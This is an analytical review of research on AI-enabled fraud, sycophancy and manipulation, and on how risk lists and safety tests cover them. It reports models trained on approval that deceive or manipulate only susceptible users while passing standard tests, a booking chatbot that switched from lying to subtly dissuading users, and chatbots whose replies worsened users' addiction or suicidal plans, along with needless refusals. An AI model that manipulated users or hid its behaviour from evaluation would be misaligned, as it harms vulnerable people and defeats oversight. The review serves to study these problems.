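Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often barely detected the change in the model's behaviour. When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored no differently from the original. This makes sense, because a test prompt without the cue gets the same good answer that the other 98% of users get. Other language models detected the more blatant cases when given conversations like those used in training, but outsiders do not normally have access to those conversations.

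The obvious remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data, even when it made up 75% of the training examples, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, but it improved scores on the standard tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Filtering out harmful conversations with another model before training worked better. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying, but the chatbot then learned to talk people out of booking, which is harder to notice.

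The study's main limitation is that it involved no real people. Williams and colleagues concede that their advice setting is unrealistic. Real users who are vulnerable to flattery probably also rate chatbots less consistently than simulated ones. The largest model had 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Training over conversations of up to ten steps was too unstable to produce more harm than training over one or two, so the study does not demonstrate slow manipulation over weeks. It is good evidence that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but weak evidence about how often commercial training does.

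OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is the closest real case. The update included several changes, one of which added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Its automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-launch test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

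The diagnosis was early, and it is hard to know how much the ratings contributed because the changes were combined. OpenAI also did not report that the model had singled out susceptible users. But the episode shows a weakness in testing by popularity, since a trial that measures how much people like a chatbot is likely to favour one that flatters them.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a later study of real conversations, found a similar problem with ratings. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations that risked weakening their control over their own beliefs and choices. Training a model on these ratings could reward the behaviour that creates this risk. However, the ratings covered whole conversations, and the researchers could not know how the same users would have rated better replies.

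### Where sycophancy comes from

Recent research suggests that sycophancy has several causes, so developers may not be able to fix it by concentrating on preference training alone.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed the effect mathematically. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common form of preference training.) Suppose that a user holds a false belief, and that before preference training the model agrees with it with probability *p* and otherwise corrects it. When the training is light, the change in *p* is approximately

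training strength × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting).

Sycophancy grows if agreeing with the user earns more reward on average, which can happen when the people rating the answers prefer agreement. With heavier training, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can outweigh the rest, so average reward alone does not determine whether sycophancy grows. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues often found gaps in reward between agreeing and other answers, and these gaps changed the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried.

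The formula also implies that preference training can only amplify a tendency the model already has. If the model agrees half the time, *p* × (1 − *p*) is 0.25, but if it agrees 1% of the time, the product is about 0.01, so the same training would have roughly 25 times less effect in the second case.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small open models, using three tests. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training examples may be more responsible for sycophancy than users' preferences. But other companies' models had written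 many of those examples, and those models had gone through preference training themselves, so human approval could still have had an indirect influence.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) may explain part of the disagreement in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, which traces two behaviours to different stages of training. They tested 13 versions of models from five families. After pretraining, every model already deferred to claims in the question, such as "I think the answer is B". Giving up a correct answer when the user objected was largely absent after pretraining but present in every model with later training. Later training includes fine-tuning on examples, so this result does not single out preference training either.

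The two studies still seem to conflict on one point, because the pretrained models that Yang and colleagues tested often gave up correct answers under pressure. The results may differ because the simulated users in that study went on to offer arguments and citations, while Yao and colleagues used a plain objection that gave no reason.

Neither study trained a model on ratings from identifiable kinds of users, so neither contradicts the targeting that Williams and colleagues found. But they do undermine the inference that a chatbot flatters because its developer trained it on approval, since it may have learned to flatter from the examples it was trained on.

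### Who pays for the harm

When a fraudster uses a paid voice-cloning service to steal someone's savings, the company earns a fee while the victim bears the loss. Economists call this kind of cost to outsiders an *externality*. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers should bear some of the cost of harmful uses because they profit from beneficial ones, but they say no legal tool existed to enforce this when they wrote. They add that defending against misuse places a heavy burden on everyone else. For example, people can no longer assume that a realistic video is authentic, so they have to check it in other ways.

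A company that looks hard for ways criminals could use its model may find some that it cannot prevent, and would then have to admit that it knew about them when it released the model. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is in the company's interest not to find out, and recommend that outsiders lead such tests. They also advise caution about the outsiders' own funders and interests.

The premise is weaker when the system itself manipulates users. Yang and colleagues note that developers tend to benefit from the engagement that sycophancy brings, while users bear most of the risk. But users are also customers, who can complain, leave or sue. OpenAI withdrew its update within days, and it now faces lawsuits over how ChatGPT treats its users. A third party deceived by a caller with a cloned voice has no subscription to cancel and probably cannot tell which company's tool the caller used.

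It is also unclear whether developers should always pay. The *least cost avoider* principle assigns the duty to prevent a harm to whoever can do so most cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this principle in proposing that anyone who hosts a model be required to monitor and report misuse. For some frauds, though, a bank or a phone network may be able to intervene more cheaply. Weak incentives are a reason to suspect that developers give these harms too little attention, but we could confirm this only by looking at what they test.

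### Early warnings and useful refusals

Even if all five premises are true, tests of the model alone are still useful. Weidinger and colleagues call them "critical, but insufficient" and think they can give early warning of harm. Nobody can use a system for a cloned-voice scam unless it can imitate a voice, so when a test finds a new ability, banks and phone companies can learn what to prepare for. Narayanan and Kapoor want early warning to be the purpose of red teaming, in which experts attack a system to see what it will do. Their example is an AI system that could research a target on social media, write the phishing email, take over the account and hide the evidence.

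Refusals also stop some misuse, but they probably deter amateurs and small operations more than large ones. If refusals add $0.16 of labour to every contact, the $0.05 scam costs $0.21 per contact and is no longer profitable. But if the fraudster can spend $500 once to find a way around the refusals and then send a million messages, that adds only a twentieth of a cent per message.

### Compared with what?

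Fraud is much older than AI, so the total amount of fraud involving AI is a poor measure of how much harm AI adds. Kapoor and colleagues focus on *marginal risk*, the additional risk compared with what people could already do. They study open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download. Developers cannot easily monitor these models or take them back. The framework compares open models with closed models or older technology in six steps: identify the threat, identify the existing risk, identify the existing defences, look for evidence of added risk, consider how easily people could defend against it, and state the uncertainties and assumptions.

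The Zanetti case gives some idea of the existing risk from the fake bail call, and the existing defences are fairly clear. Evidence of added risk is hard to get, since nobody knows how many victims paid only because the voice was a good copy.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six, including those on targeted phishing and voice-cloning scams. The phishing study, for instance, did not examine whether open models help messages get past email services' protections. They stress that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily flawed. They did find a considerable added risk for sexual images made without consent, which sub-domain 4.3 groups with fraud, because open models let people without technical skill produce images of a specific person.

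Progress since then seems limited. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that developers use inconsistent baselines, and that capability-based criteria are poorly suited to risks that a model's performance does not reveal.

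*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating added risk in absolute terms, because a small percentage increase in a common harm can be worse than a large one in a rare harm. Fraud is common, so even a small percentage increase could affect many people.

The choice of baseline can also hide a gradual increase in risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI with one that includes the riskiest models already available. Against the second baseline, each new model may look only slightly riskier while the total risk keeps growing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scam contact initially costs $1 and each new model cuts that cost by 10%. Each developer could truthfully report a small change, but after 16 models the cost is about $0.19, and a scam that brings in $0.20 per contact has become profitable.

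Judging a system's risk by comparison with its competitors is particularly problematic when the system itself manipulates users. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, considers this measure, known as marginal risk, generally sensible. But it warns that some harms, such as a chatbot giving bad health advice, are likely to grow with the number of users. A company that relaxes its safeguards because a competitor already has may therefore expose its own users to a harm they would otherwise have avoided. For example, a second companion app that pleads with people not to leave manipulates its own users, even if it is no worse than the first.

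## How often risk lists name fraud and manipulation

If weak incentives lead developers to neglect fraud and manipulation, the neglect should show in the risks they write down. Rao and colleagues compared three collections: the risks developers describe in model cards, the risks researchers list in the MIT AI Risk Repository, and the harms in the AI Incident Database. Fraud was much more common among the incidents than in either list of risks. The gap is large for developers, though its size depends on the counting method. For researchers, it is small in one comparison and large in another.

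### From model cards to risk mentions

The model cards came from Hugging Face, a website where companies, research groups and hobbyists share AI models. In July 2024 it held 765,973 models, of which 461,181 had a card. Rao and colleagues found sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse or similar subjects in 64,116 of the cards (14%).

Most of these sections were effectively empty. In 52,983 cards, the developer had left the request for details about risks in Hugging Face's default template unanswered. Others only referred the reader to another card. The remaining 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, contained 37,401 mentions of risks. After removing the many duplicates and merging similar statements, the researchers had 2,863 distinct risks.

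Rao and colleagues suspect that many newer models are modified versions of older ones, and that their developers reuse the original text. *Responsible AI in Open Ecosystems* (2024), a study of documentation on Hugging Face, suggests that open-source communities may also keep silent because they fear losing users if they disclose risks too strictly. Neither explanation is specific to fraud. A card with no risk section doesn't mention bias either, so the empty cards are evidence of poor risk reporting in general.

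The other two collections are far smaller. The Repository then contained 967 risks from 43 published frameworks, and the AI Incident Database contained 869 incidents as of January 2025.

### Sorting risks with a language model

There were too many cards to read by hand, so Rao and colleagues used GPT-4o to identify sections that discussed risks, then rewrite each risk as a short statement beginning with a verb, such as "Underperforms on non-English languages". On a test sample of 50 cards, its results agreed with those of human annotators 90% of the time.

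GPT-4o then assigned each risk to one of the Repository's seven domains and to a sub-domain within it. Its answers varied between attempts, so the researchers ran every classification three times and kept a category only if it came up at least twice. They classified the incidents the same way. For the Repository's risks, they used the labels its team had assigned by hand.

The classifier agreed with human labels on 84% of a sample of 50 risks, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points because the sample was small. In a larger test, GPT-4o classified the Repository's risks without seeing the existing labels and chose the same domain 83% of the time. That figure covers only the seven domains, and choosing the right sub-domain is probably harder.

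Rao and colleagues also reviewed the classifications of developers' risks by hand and judged fewer than 1% to be wrong. This check may understate how often a person classifying the risks from scratch would have chosen a different domain, because many risks fit more than one and a reviewer may accept any reasonable label. For example, one entry in the Repository covers the risk that AI-generated content can spread false information, discrimination and privacy leaks. The Repository's team had put it under discrimination and GPT-4o put it under misinformation, and both choices seem reasonable.

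### What each group lists

The table gives each category's share of the three collections, taken from the appendix to the preprint of the study.

| Category | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44.5% | 17.6% | 27.5% |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 37.3% | 23.3% | 23.9% |
| Misinformation | 10.2% | 5.8% | 12.9% |
| Malicious use | 4.0% | 16.6% | 22.4% |
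| *of which sub-domain 4.3* | *2.4%* | *4.6%* | *14.7%* |
| Privacy and security | 2.9% | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Overreliance and loss of agency | 0.6% | 7.0% | 1.5% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 0.5% | 18.1% | 3.6% |

Malicious use's share of incidents is 5.6 times its share of developers' mentions, but only 1.3 times its share of researchers' mentions. On these figures, the claim that both groups overlook malicious use is much better supported for developers than for researchers.

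But malicious use covers several harms, and the ones researchers list most often differ from the ones most common in the incident database. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm account for 5.0% of researchers' risks but only eight of the 869 incidents. Disinformation and surveillance have similar shares in both collections, at 5.9% and 6.8%. Most of the difference is in sub-domain 4.3, which covers fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. The ratio of incidents to risks there is 3.2 to 1 for researchers and 6 to 1 for developers.

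Sub-domain 4.3 makes up 66% of the malicious-use incidents, 61% of developers' malicious-use mentions and 27% of researchers'. Developers rarely write about misuse but usually mean fraud or something close to it when they do, while researchers write about misuse often and tend to mean other kinds. The share of incidents is also high in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which puts 329 of 426 malicious-use incidents (77%) in the same sub-domain.

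Rao and colleagues extend their claim to misinformation, where the pattern is different. The developers' share is fairly close to the incident share (10.2% against 12.9%), while the researchers' share is less than half the incident share. Rao and colleagues also write that the largest share of incidents involves malicious use and misinformation, but this is true only of the two categories combined, at 35%. The largest single category is discrimination and toxicity.

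### Could the classifier have produced the gap?

The researchers used GPT-4o's labels for incidents and human labels for the Repository. This difference matters because GPT-4o seems more likely than people to label something as malicious use. In the test on the Repository, it assigned 32 risks to malicious use that the Repository's team had placed elsewhere, more than for any other domain that Rao and colleagues report. One of these risks was that anonymous people can accumulate resources online, with the inventor of Bitcoin as the example.

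If GPT-4o had labelled both collections, as many as 193 of the 967 risks might have counted as malicious use, instead of 161. Malicious use would then make up as much as 20% of risks, compared with 22.4% of incidents, and the ratio between the two shares would fall to about 1.1 to 1. The actual number of risks would probably be lower than 193, because GPT-4o probably also missed some that people had classified as malicious use. Still, the difference in labelling could explain a good part of the gap the researchers found for malicious use as a whole.

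It could not explain the gap in sub-domain 4.3. Even if all 32 extra risks had belonged there, the researchers' share would have risen only from 4.6% to 7.9%, about half the share among incidents.

The problem is smaller for developers, since GPT-4o labelled both the risks they mentioned and the incidents. If it applied the malicious-use label too often in both, the errors would partly cancel out, though perhaps not exactly, because a model card might contain only a vague phrase while an incident report describes a particular event.

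### Shares have to sum to 100%

Fraud can make up a low share of developers' warnings because they ignore it or because they warn much more about other risks. Suppose two developers each warn once about fraud, but one adds three warnings about bias and the other adds thirty. Fraud makes up 25% of the first developer's warnings and about 3% of the second's.

There is a similar pattern in the model cards. Discrimination and system failures together make up 82% of developers' mentions, compared with 51% of incidents and 41% of researchers' risks. Removing these two categories from all three collections leaves 6,820 mentions, 422 incidents and 572 researchers' risks. The remaining categories have the following shares of those totals.

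| Share of what remains | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 22% | 28% | 46% |
| *of which sub-domain 4.3* | *13%* | *8%* | *30%* |
| Misinformation | 56% | 10% | 27% |
| Overreliance and loss of agency | 3% | 12% | 3% |

The developers' gap for malicious use falls from 5.6:1 to about 2.1:1. More than half of the original ratio therefore came from how much developers write about bias and technical failures, but that does not explain the remaining gap.

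The researchers' gap grows instead, to 1.6 to 1 for malicious use and almost 4 to 1 for sub-domain 4.3. By this measure, researchers neglect fraud more than developers do, which reverses the order in the first table.

The result for misinformation changes even more. Developers seemed to mention it slightly less often than the incidents would suggest, but with the two largest categories excluded, they mention it about twice as often as the incidents would suggest. The conclusion is not very secure, because its direction depends on which categories are included in the denominator.

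Removing categories can also skew the comparison. Developers do care about bias, and if they are willing to write only a few lines about risk, warnings about bias may well crowd out warnings about fraud. The original shares are therefore the better measure of how developers divide their attention. The adjusted shares are more useful for testing whether developers pass over fraud in particular among subjects outside their usual concerns. They do seem to, but by a factor of about two rather than nearly six.

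The study's most direct evidence that developers seldom write about fraud is probably how few cards mention it. GPT-4o assigned 912 of developers' mentions to sub-domain 4.3. Even if each came from a different card, fewer than one in ten of the 9,668 cards with real risk content would mention anything in that category. Discrimination and toxicity received 16,645 mentions, or about 1.7 for every such card.

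### Copied warnings

Rao and colleagues included copied text in the comparison, so a warning that appears in 100 cards counts 100 times. They reason that the same risk or harm can also recur in the other two collections. This is true of the Repository, where several frameworks may name the same risk. But the AI Incident Database groups reports about the same event, so a fraud counts once however many media reports cover it. The database's 869 incidents came from 4,406 media reports.

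The 37,401 mentions cover only 2,863 distinct risks, so each risk appears about 13 times on average. Copying could distort fraud's share of the mentions in either direction. If 500 developers copy a popular model's card that contains ten warnings about bias and one about fraud, they add 5,000 mentions of bias and 500 of fraud. If the original card leaves fraud out, the copies lower fraud's share, even though only one developer decided to omit it.

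Bias seems to dominate even without the copies. In a list of the most frequent risks after consolidation, perpetuating biases in the training data has a count of 66. Impersonating people or organisations without their consent has a count of four, although it is one of the two most frequent risks in the domain of malicious use.

Copying also means that the confidence intervals for the differences between the collections understate the uncertainty about developers. The method used to calculate them assumes independent observations, but five hundred copies of one card are closer to a single observation.

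Copied warnings should count when the question is what users learn, because someone who downloads a model sees the warning wherever it came from. But they are poor evidence of what developers have thought about. A developer who copies a model card that doesn't mention fraud has not necessarily considered fraud and dismissed it.

### Different models and different harms

Many models on Hugging Face would be of little use to a fraudster. A model that sorts product reviews into positive and negative cannot clone a voice, for example, so its developers have no reason to mention scams in its model card. Some of the most striking frauds involve synthetic video or speech, but 62% of the models on the site are language models, and only 17% of the risks in the cards concern models that produce something other than text.

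Developers seem to mention misuse more where it is more plausible. Models that accept several kinds of input, such as text and images, account for 14% of the malicious-use mentions, a larger share than in any other category. The share of malicious use also rose about fourfold between an October 2022 collection of cards and the one from July 2024, though only to 4%. Rao and colleagues think the spread of models that accept several kinds of input probably explains part of the increase. This suggests that some developers respond to what their models can do.

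The incident database also includes failures of much older kinds of AI, such as a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear spray and injured workers, and an image search in which the first female "CEO" was a Barbie doll. Limiting the incidents to generative AI would probably raise the share of fraud, because it would remove many such cases. Limiting the cards to generative models would remove the review sorters and might raise the developers' share too. Together, these changes could widen or narrow the gap.

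Some of the systems in the news never appear in the cards, because a company that runs a chatbot or voice-cloning service on its own servers does not need to publish it on Hugging Face. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that they left out risks that developers describe elsewhere, including in internal company records. Their evidence therefore covers people who share models openly, many of whom have no safety staff, and may not represent the largest AI companies well.

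Sub-domain 4.3 also covers plagiarism and sexual deepfakes, so not all of its 128 incidents are frauds in the ordinary sense. In one clear case of fraud, scammers used deepfake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada. The sub-domain may also miss some phishing, which may fall under disinformation instead. The 15% is best understood as the share of incidents in which people used AI to deceive or humiliate particular victims. An unknown part of that share is fraud for money.

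### Manipulation by the system

Sub-domain 4.3 mostly covers what people do with AI. Slattery and colleagues attributed 81% of its risks to humans and 6% to AI systems, and the rest were unclear or involved both. The sub-domain's share is therefore weak evidence of whether people neglect manipulation by AI systems themselves.

The category closest to a chatbot manipulating its user is overreliance and loss of agency, where the pattern for researchers is reversed. They devote 7.0% of their risks to it, nearly five times its 1.5% share of incidents. Developers devote 0.6%, less than half its share of incidents. Without the two largest categories, it makes up about 3% of both developers' risks and incidents.

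The incident share comes from only 13 events, so a few more cases like those in the recent lawsuits against OpenAI would change it considerably. The data stop in January 2025, two months before Michael Lines had the conversation described in his complaint. Cases in which people slowly come to depend on a chatbot may also never make the news. The figures count against a general claim that researchers ignore harms from how people interact with AI, but they do not show that researchers worry too much about overreliance.

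Rao and colleagues suggest that experts underrate malicious use and misinformation because both depend on unpredictable human behaviour. That may not explain why researchers neglect fraud, because they often list overreliance, which also depends on human behaviour. Unpredictability might still explain why developers rarely mention either fraud or overreliance.

The results differed when Rao and colleagues sorted developers' mentions with Google DeepMind's scheme. Fraud received 503 mentions (1.3%), and persuasion and manipulation received 389 (1.0%). Human autonomy and integrity harms, the wider category that includes persuasion and manipulation, made up 4.1% of developers' mentions. But Velázquez and colleagues, whose 2024 study Rao and colleagues cite, used the same scheme and found that this category was one of the most frequent among incidents.

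Harms to human autonomy are among the most common incidents under DeepMind's scheme, while overreliance and loss of agency make up 1.5% of incidents under another. This is probably because DeepMind's category also covers the use of a person's likeness without consent, which can include many deepfakes. Under both schemes, developers seem to mention these harms less often than they appear in the news, but neither scheme shows how many incidents involve a system manipulating its own user.

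### What the frameworks cover in 2026

The Repository has grown from 967 risks to 1,725 and from 43 documents to 74 since Rao and colleagues used it, but the share of risks in sub-domain 4.3 has hardly changed. Slattery and colleagues report a share of 5% in the 2026 version, compared with 4.6% in the earlier one.

They also report how many documents mention each sub-domain at least once. This is a better measure of neglect because a framework that divides fraud into six types counts only once. Sub-domain 4.3 appears in 37% of the documents, and their supplementary table of individual documents marks 27 that cover it. The other two malicious-use sub-domains appear more often, with cyberattacks and weapons in 60% of documents and disinformation and surveillance in 51%.

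Most published frameworks contain no risk that the Repository's team classified as fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. This doesn't show that fraud is especially neglected, because the typical framework covers only eight of the 24 sub-domains. The average sub-domain appears in about 35% of frameworks, and fraud appears in slightly more. AI security vulnerabilities appear in 34% and overreliance in 33%. Researchers therefore give fraud ordinary coverage, even though it accounts for an unusually large share of incidents.

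The 27 documents are not entirely independent, since three are successive versions of the Google DeepMind taxonomy. An unmarked document may still discuss fraud, because the Repository's team put each risk into the single most relevant category, and a risk that involves scams may be listed under another heading. For example, the 2024 document from NIST, the US standards agency, has no mark for 4.3 but has marks for disinformation and cyberattacks, and some of its material on those topics could concern scams.

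Newer additions may cover fraud and manipulation slightly more often. Of the first 43 documents in the table, 14 (33%) cover sub-domain 4.3, compared with 13 of the remaining 31 (42%). If the table lists documents in the order the team added them, coverage has risen, but with so few documents the difference could easily be due to chance.

The Repository excludes documents about a single category of risk because Slattery and colleagues wanted broad classifications. A paper devoted to AI-generated phishing would not qualify, while a general framework with one line on scams would. Hundreds of specialists could therefore be studying fraud without adding an entry. The low share is evidence about the people who write general lists of AI risks, but only weak evidence about research as a whole.

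### Should a risk list match the incidents?

The claim of neglect rests on the assumption that a harm's share of a risk list should roughly match its share of incidents. This is doubtful, because an incident database counts events, so a common harm appears many times, whereas a framework is closer to a checklist and needs to name each harm only once. Falls are much more common than fires or gas leaks, but a home safety leaflet that mentions each of them once is not neglecting falls.

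The version of the Repository that Rao and colleagues used had 23 sub-domains, so each would have had a share of about 4% if every framework had named each one exactly once. The researchers' actual share for sub-domain 4.3 was close to that, at 4.6%. The gap between 4.6% and 14.7% may therefore reflect the difference between a checklist and a count of events more than researchers' priorities. The 63% of frameworks with no entry for fraud are harder to excuse this way, because a checklist can fairly be criticised for missing items.

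Frequency is also only one reason to care about a risk. An attack with an AI-designed biological weapon could kill a great many people, and a risk list that included such attacks only after the first one would be of little use. The Repository does not record how likely or severe its risks are. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which maintains it, has separately asked 272 experts to rank AI risks by severity. Such a ranking would be a more natural guide to priorities than how often a risk appears in print.

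Rao and colleagues accept this argument in some cases. Researchers list socioeconomic harm and overreliance more often than the incidents would suggest, and Rao and colleagues call this forward-looking because such harms develop slowly and rarely make the news. But they call it a blind spot when researchers list malicious use less often than the incidents would suggest. If incident shares are an unreliable standard for socioeconomic harm and overreliance, it is not obvious why they should be reliable for malicious use.

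Treating the two differently is defensible. Leaving out a harm that is already happening is a plainer mistake than listing one that has not yet happened, because the evidence was available. Listing a harm early has little downside and may turn out to be wise. This defence supports requiring every general framework to mention fraud, but it does not show that fraud should fill 15% of the list.

Developers may leave fraud out of model cards partly because they write the cards for their users, and the victims of fraud are mostly other people. A user who reads that a model performs badly on non-English text can choose another model, but a warning about scams does little to stop a scammer, and the person who later receives the call will never see the card. If so, the omission doesn't show that developers are unaware of the danger.

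Some readers could still use such a warning. A company that builds a phone service on a shared speech model might add a consent check if it read in the model's card that criminals clone voices. For this purpose, the share of mentions matters far less than whether the cards for models that can imitate a real person describe that ability and what someone might do with the result.

The one example that Rao and colleagues discuss at length is a model card for a text-to-video model, which lists "outputs realistic faces" as a risk. This phrase could refer to fraud, political disinformation, sexual deepfakes or nothing in particular. They recommend that every risk statement specify the situation in which harm might occur. A more useful version might warn that someone could use the model to impersonate an executive in a video meeting and ask an employee to transfer money.

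## What safety tests and company frameworks cover

A developer can mention fraud in a model card without testing for it or changing any release decision. Safety tests are therefore better evidence of what developers take seriously, as are company frameworks, which set out what a developer will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Reviews of the tests available in 2023 found few for the categories that contain fraud and manipulation, and very few of any kind that involved people. Several frameworks now cover harmful manipulation, but usually at a scale far beyond a single user. Most frameworks leave fraud to usage policies and the staff who investigate misuse.

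### Two counts of safety tests

Weidinger and colleagues, who proposed the three layers, also collected all the safety evaluations of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023. They included sets of prompts with a way of scoring the answers, and methods such as expert attacks or experiments with users, but only if someone had applied them to a generative system and reported the results.

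Starting from a group's own knowledge is convenient but can miss work in other fields. For a follow-up paper, *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (2024), Rauh, Marchal and colleagues searched academic databases and the websites of AI policy organisations. They also checked developers' technical documents, followed citations and invited submissions through an online form. They found more than 200 evaluations from January 2018 to mid-December 2023, all in English.

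Ninety-five of these tested for representation and toxicity harms, such as whether a model stereotypes women. Even here coverage was narrow, since 23% of the 95 measured bias through links between two genders and various occupations. Rauh and colleagues found the thinnest coverage in malicious use, human autonomy and integrity, and socioeconomic and environmental harms. Google DeepMind's scheme puts fraud and manipulation in the first two categories.

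The finding is better supported for manipulation than for fraud. Both the 2023 review and its follow-up listed human autonomy among the three weakest areas, but only the follow-up listed malicious use. The 2023 review listed information and safety harms instead. Malicious use also includes weapons, so a test in that category may have nothing to do with scams.

Both reviews found only four evaluations of audio and none of video. The Arup fraud used generated video and audio, and the call to Sharon Brightwell used a generated voice if her family's suspicion is right. Rauh and colleagues discuss transcribing speech and running a text test on the transcript as a shortcut, but warn that this would miss the harm of copying a particular person's voice. A transcript of Brightwell's call, for example, would show a woman crying about a car accident but not whose voice it sounded like.

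Most evaluations examined only the capability layer. Tests at the human interaction layer were rare, though somewhat more common for human autonomy than for most other harms. In *Beyond Static AI Evaluations*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for studies that used experiments, user research or records of real use to assess a safety risk. They took 11 from the DeepMind repository, about one in twenty of its evaluations, though the repository's own definition of the layer may cover a few more.

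Ibrahim and colleagues added ten studies they knew of from elsewhere, for a total of 21. Most had people read a model's output or hold an open-ended conversation with it. Few examined people using a model as an assistant with a task, as a fraudster would. Few deliberately recruited a particular population either, so they provide little evidence about people who might be unusually easy to deceive, such as those with memory problems.

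This is partly a matter of convenience, since anyone with access to a model can send it prompts and score the replies, while outsiders rarely see its filters or training data. Many evaluations also came from companies' announcements of new models, which focus on capabilities.

The gaps may persist partly because developers reuse existing tests. Winogender and Winobias, for example, are sets of sentences that originally tested whether a program could work out whom a pronoun refers to. Developers later adopted them as general tests of bias, and OpenAI drew on the same idea when it examined images from DALL-E 2. Rauh and colleagues note that such reuse is common when developers are short of time. It favors harms that already have tests, and in 2023 there were few fraud tests to reuse.

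### What researchers study

For the years since those reviews, the best available count covers research papers instead of tests. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, by researchers at five large AI companies and six American universities. Strauss and colleagues used a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. They also searched titles and abstracts across the wider collection for words connected with particular risks, and credited each institution according to its share of a paper's authors.

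A search for words such as "sycophancy", "persuasive" and "addictive" found six papers from companies and 16 from universities. None covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. A second search, for words such as "phishing", "spam" and "misinformation", found eight papers from companies and 53 from universities.

Strauss and colleagues present these gaps mainly as a failing of companies, which have commercial reasons not to study the harm their products do. This fits the figures for the second group of words, which appear in about 0.5% of company papers and 1.5% of university papers. But the first group appears in about 0.4% of both, even though university researchers don't sell chatbots, so commercial incentives can't be the whole explanation.

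These percentages make the neglect look worse than it is, because they are shares of all papers on generative AI, and only about 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities' are about safety. If all the papers on persuasion, sycophancy and addiction were counted as safety papers, they would make up about 2.5% of the companies' safety papers and 4% of the universities', which is still small for subjects that include how a chatbot influences its user.

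The search words are a bigger problem because they leave out "scam", "deepfake" and "voice cloning". They do include "reward-hacking", which usually means that a model scores well in training without doing the task. The collection also emphasises text models, so the search could easily have missed a paper on cloned-voice fraud. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that these institutions paid little attention to persuasion and sycophancy, but poor evidence of how much attention they paid to fraud.

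Strauss and colleagues also had two language models estimate what share of papers on testing dealt substantively with systems already in use. The estimates ranged from 15% to 35%, with many papers left unclassified. They vary too widely to measure a trend, but they are consistent with the earlier reviews' finding that most testing happens before people start using the systems.

### From 18 cases to 2,160 scenarios

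*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) bases its test on 18 reported cases in which a chatbot seemed to contribute to serious psychological harm, with three cases each of addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. In one case, a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment believed that a flirtatious Meta chatbot was a real woman. He set out to meet her, fell on the way, and later died of his injuries.

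The researchers used GPT-5 to summarise what the chatbot did in each case and what followed. They then had it invent new scenarios with the same pattern for 24 kinds of user, combining four age groups, two genders and three income levels. With five scenarios for each kind of user, the total came to

18 cases × 24 kinds of user × 5 scenarios = 2,160 scenarios.

GPT-5 next wrote the user's side of each conversation. The user starts with one or two ordinary messages, then gets steadily worse in stages of three to five messages each. The researchers adapted these stages from clinical models of how such conditions develop. In one scenario, a young child called Mia begins by telling the chatbot about her puppy. Soon she writes, "You're my secret best friend, okay?" Later she is late for ballet again and says she wanted to practise with the chatbot instead. By the last stage she is crying and threatening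 to smash her iPad unless the chatbot comes back.

The researchers sent these messages one at a time, each with the whole conversation so far, to four models: GPT-5, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Google's Gemma 3 27B, and Sao10K Euryale, a modified model popular for role-play and companionship. They then used a fifth model, GPT-5-mini, to rate whether each reply made further harm more likely, less likely or neither.

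With the ordinary opening messages excluded, GPT-5-mini rated 53% of the replies as improving the situation, 37% as making it worse and 10% as making little difference. On average across the six conditions, GPT-5's replies helped 87% of the time, compared with 57% for Gemma, 44% for Llama and 26% for Euryale.

The models were worse at noticing trouble early. Among replies that either helped or harmed, 48% were harmful at the first clinical stage and 35% at the fourth. In one suicide scenario, a user described setting up automatic bill payments, writing down passwords and putting documents in a folder for a niece, and Gemma praised this as practical and brave. The models did better when users described plain medical symptoms, such as feeling cold all the time after losing weight.

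Addiction, the condition closest to manipulation by the system, tied with homicide for the worst results, with about 55% of the non-neutral replies harmful. When a user was distressed that an update had removed a familiar AI voice, Gemma called the bond a "genuine connection" and promised to stay. That reply is warmer than a referral to a doctor but probably worse for the user. Another group of 810 harmful replies, nearly all from Llama, consisted mostly of "I can't help with that," which would count as a success in a test that rewards refusals.

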